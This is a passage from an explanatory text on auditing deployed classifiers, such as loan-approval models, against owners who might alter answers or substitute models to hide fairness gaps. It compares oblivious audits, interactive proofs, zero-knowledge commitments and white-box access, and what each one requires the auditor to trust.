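where a is the angle whose cosine is δ/τ, and W_n is the integral of sinⁿt from 0 to π/2. Their printed formula amounts to adding the second term in the numerator instead of subtracting it, which can't be right: with three answers and δ half as large as τ, it gives a probability of 1.25. The corrected formula gives 0.125. The lower bound they derive from the printed version is also too high.

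For 1,000 answers and a δ one tenth of τ, the corrected formula gives a 98% chance of detection, which is probably far too optimistic. When n is large, nearly all the sets of answers within τ of the labels are almost exactly τ away. The calculation therefore assumes an honest model that barely passes, so the slightest alteration pushes it over the limit. A real model may be well inside the limit, in which case its owner could alter some answers without exceeding it.

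Experiments by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues confirm that an owner can often hide a large gap without exceeding the error limit. The researchers trained models to predict employment from Minnesota census data and to recognise attributes such as smiling in photographs of celebrities, and set the limit to match the most accurate model they could train. Across the datasets, owners could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. As the number of audited cases grew from 100 to 5,000, the gap an owner could hide fell to zero only for smiling. Smiling is easy to recognise, so good models make few errors and the auditor can set a strict limit.

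Repayment is much harder to predict than a smile, so an auditor of loans should probably expect the weaker result. The test also can't detect a lender that shows her an accurate, fair classifier and uses a different one for applicants, because her labelled cases record what happened to past borrowers, and a good classifier will fit them whether the lender uses it or not.

### Hiding which answers count

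Oblivious audits prevent the owner from adjusting its answers to the particular inputs the auditor will use. The protocol in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* has three steps:

1. The auditor and the owner agree on a large set of candidate inputs.
2. The owner labels all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of the answers, which prevents it from changing them later.
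3. The auditor retrieves the answers for a random part of the set, without the owner learning which part.

Step 3 uses private information retrieval. The auditor sends an encrypted request, the owner's computer combines it with the whole table of answers, and only the auditor can decrypt the result.

Hiding the requests doesn't show that the answers came from the deployed classifier. The auditor therefore includes k inputs whose real answers she already knows, for example because she has applied for those loans as an ordinary customer. If the owner altered m of its N answers, she catches at least one altered answer with probability

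$$1-\Big(1-\frac{q\,m}{N}\Big)^k$$

where q is the chance that the owner fails to recognise one of these inputs. The table shows the calculated chance of detection for k = 50 and q = 0.8 when an owner hides half of its gap.

| Data and groups compared | Ordinary audit | Oblivious audit |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, by race | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, by gender | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 20% | 36% |
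| Hate speech on Twitter, by language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Detection is rare on the Twitter data because the owner needs to alter very few answers. The gap is less than one percentage point, and the smaller group makes up only 8% of the inputs.

The improvement in the other rows is less impressive than it looks. In the ordinary audit, the simulated owner removes exactly half of its gap. In the oblivious audit, it removes the whole gap to allow for an unlucky draw, so it alters about twice the share of answers. An owner that removed only half in the oblivious audit would alter the same share as in the ordinary audit, and the auditor would catch it about as rarely. It would fail the fairness test about half the time, but some owners might accept that risk.

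Retrieval is fast and uses little data. For a table of 128 KiB, which holds about a million yes-or-no answers, one retrieval takes about a millisecond and uses 8 KiB of data, not counting the initial setup. For a table of 8 GiB, it takes 3.6 seconds and uses 2.4 MiB. The main burden is that the owner has to label the whole candidate set, which was twice as large as the audited part in these experiments.

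An auditor can extract a tree from answers obtained this way, since the digest fixes one answer for each input. But she can't sample new inputs from P for each path as the tree grows, so she has to run CART on a fixed set. With 2,000 candidates, a balanced tree four tests deep has only 125 inputs in each leaf.

### Letting the owner do most of the work

Some audits are expensive because a person has to judge every output, for example to measure how often a chatbot gives harmful advice. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes a way for the model's owner to do most of this work without the auditor having to trust the owner's results.

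The owner claims a number, such as "the classifier approves 60% of applicants". The auditor should accept the claim if it is within ε_c of the truth and reject it if the error is more than ε_f. Between these limits, either verdict is allowed. The tolerance gap is g = ε_f − ε_c. With ε_c at 1 percentage point and ε_f at 6, g is 0.05. The simplest version of the protocol then works as follows:

1. The auditor draws 7,952 random applicants and sends them to the owner.
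2. The owner runs the classifier on all of them and returns every answer.
3. The auditor checks that the average of the answers is close to the claimed 60%.
4. She picks 143 of the applicants at random, evaluates them herself, and rejects the claim if any answer differs.

Suppose the true approval rate is below 54%. If the sample is reasonably representative, the owner can pass step 3 only by giving false answers for at least g/4, or 1.25%, of the applicants. The chance that 143 random checks miss all of these is 0.9875^143, or about 17%. There is at most another 17% chance that the sample is unrepresentative, so the auditor accepts a false claim at most a third of the time. To reduce that rate to 5%, she needs 294 checks and the owner needs 14,023 evaluations.

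In general, the auditor evaluates on the order of 1/g cases and an honest owner on the order of 1/g². Halving g doubles her work and quadruples the owner's. Couteau and colleagues prove that neither can do fundamentally better.

The auditor still has to find all 7,952 applicants herself. For real populations, Couteau and colleagues prove that she generally must collect on the order of 1/g² cases. Artificial cases are easier to obtain. If a public program generates them from random numbers, a lottery draw can determine the audit set after the owner has fixed its model. The owner then evaluates the set once, and any number of auditors can check the results. But the certificate covers only the artificial population, which may represent small groups badly.

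Calculating a demographic parity gap between two groups requires four such claims, two for each group. One gives the group's share of all applicants, and the other gives the share of all applicants who belong to the group and are approved. If older applicants are 10% of the population, an error of 0.5 percentage points in the share who are older and approved becomes an error of 5 points in their approval rate. The auditor therefore needs a much smaller g, unless she can sample older applicants directly.

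The owner's judges and the auditor's may also disagree about what counts as harmful. If they disagree completely on 1% of outputs and agree on the rest, the usable gap shrinks from 0.05 to 0.03, and both sides need nearly three times as many evaluations. The protocol can't work if the average disagreement reaches half of g.

For loans, where each answer costs almost nothing, the protocol saves the auditor little. It also assumes that the model stays fixed and that her 143 checks reach the same model as the owner's evaluations. An owner who controls the checks and the evaluations could use a substitute model for both. A sensible variation would be to submit the 143 checks as undercover applications through the ordinary process, which would tie the owner's claim to the deployed classifier without requiring thousands of applications.

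### Proving that the same model answered

Cryptography offers a more direct solution. The lender publishes a commitment to its model, a short code computed from the model's parameters. The code doesn't reveal the parameters, and the lender can't later find different parameters that match it. For each decision, the lender can then supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed model produced that answer but reveals nothing else about the model.

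*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes OATH, a system that extends this to real customers. The auditor first certifies the model. Once the lender deploys it, the auditor receives commitments to customers' queries and to the answers they got. The lender can then prove that these answers were fair and came from the certified model, without showing the auditor anyone's application. OATH's design accounts for the possibility that the lender, the customers or the auditor may be dishonest.

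The proof's value depends on the data used. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* warns that an owner who chooses the dataset for the first phase can forge one on which the model looks fair. Couteau and colleagues similarly point out that such proofs in general show that someone carried out a computation correctly, and that it is hard to derive a statistical guarantee about the model from this.

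These methods also require the owner's active cooperation and may need a lot of computation, whereas private information retrieval needs no change to the model. One alternative is secure hardware, which runs the model in a sealed part of a chip and certifies what it ran, but the auditor must then trust the chip's manufacturer.

### Access beyond queries

A regulator could also ask for the model itself. Casper and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors can investigate far more with access to a model's weights and internal activity and information about its training and deployment. They can search for failures more efficiently, see what the model computes, and use the developer's documents to help decide where to look.

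Owners may refuse to give an auditor access to the model because it may be a trade secret and someone could steal or leak a copy. Casper and colleagues respond that technical, physical and legal safeguards can keep these risks small. The auditor could work on the owner's premises or run tests through an interface that never releases the weights. This seems reasonable for a regulator with a legal duty of confidentiality, but less so for a large number of independent researchers.

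Having the model files makes it much easier for an auditor to check whether the lender uses that model, though it doesn't prove that the lender does. She can run recorded applications through her copy and compare the results with the decisions that applicants received. If 300 randomly chosen decisions all match, she can be 95% confident that at most 1% of decisions differ. She doesn't have to guess anyone's gender from a name, because she has the exact inputs. The records must come from applicants or another independent source, since a lender that hands over the wrong model could also hand over matching records.

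### What the auditor still has to trust

Tree extraction requires that the same input always get the same answer and that this answer be the one an applicant would receive. The table shows how far each remedy meets these two requirements.

| Remedy | What the auditor must trust | Does it restore the fixed function? |
|---|---|---|
| Two sources | the public source isn't altered for her, and she knows how accurate her matching is | no, but it can show that the function is wrong |
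| Prior knowledge | her labels are right, and the owner doesn't know them | no, it only tests whether the answers are plausible |
| Oblivious audit | the cryptography, and the owner doesn't recognise the inputs she already knows | for the candidate set, but only the known inputs connect it to real decisions |
| Interactive proof | the model is fixed, and her own checks reach it | no, it assumes one |
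| Commitment with zero-knowledge proofs | the cryptography, and the proofs cover every real decision | yes |
| Copy of the model | the recorded decisions are genuine | yes, if the copy reproduces them |

The first two remedies are the easiest to use, because they need little or no cooperation from the owner. An auditor could extract the tree through the audit interface and then run a two-source test on a few hundred real decisions. If the test finds nothing, large substitutions are unlikely. To rule out small ones, she needs one of the last two remedies.

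Hidden context is harder to deal with. Labelled cases don't contain it, nor do candidate inputs that nobody has submitted as an application. Because real decisions do reflect it, a two-source test or a replay of recorded applications can show that something is missing, but not what. Zero-knowledge proofs help only if they cover everything that enters the decision, including any program that chooses which model handles an application.
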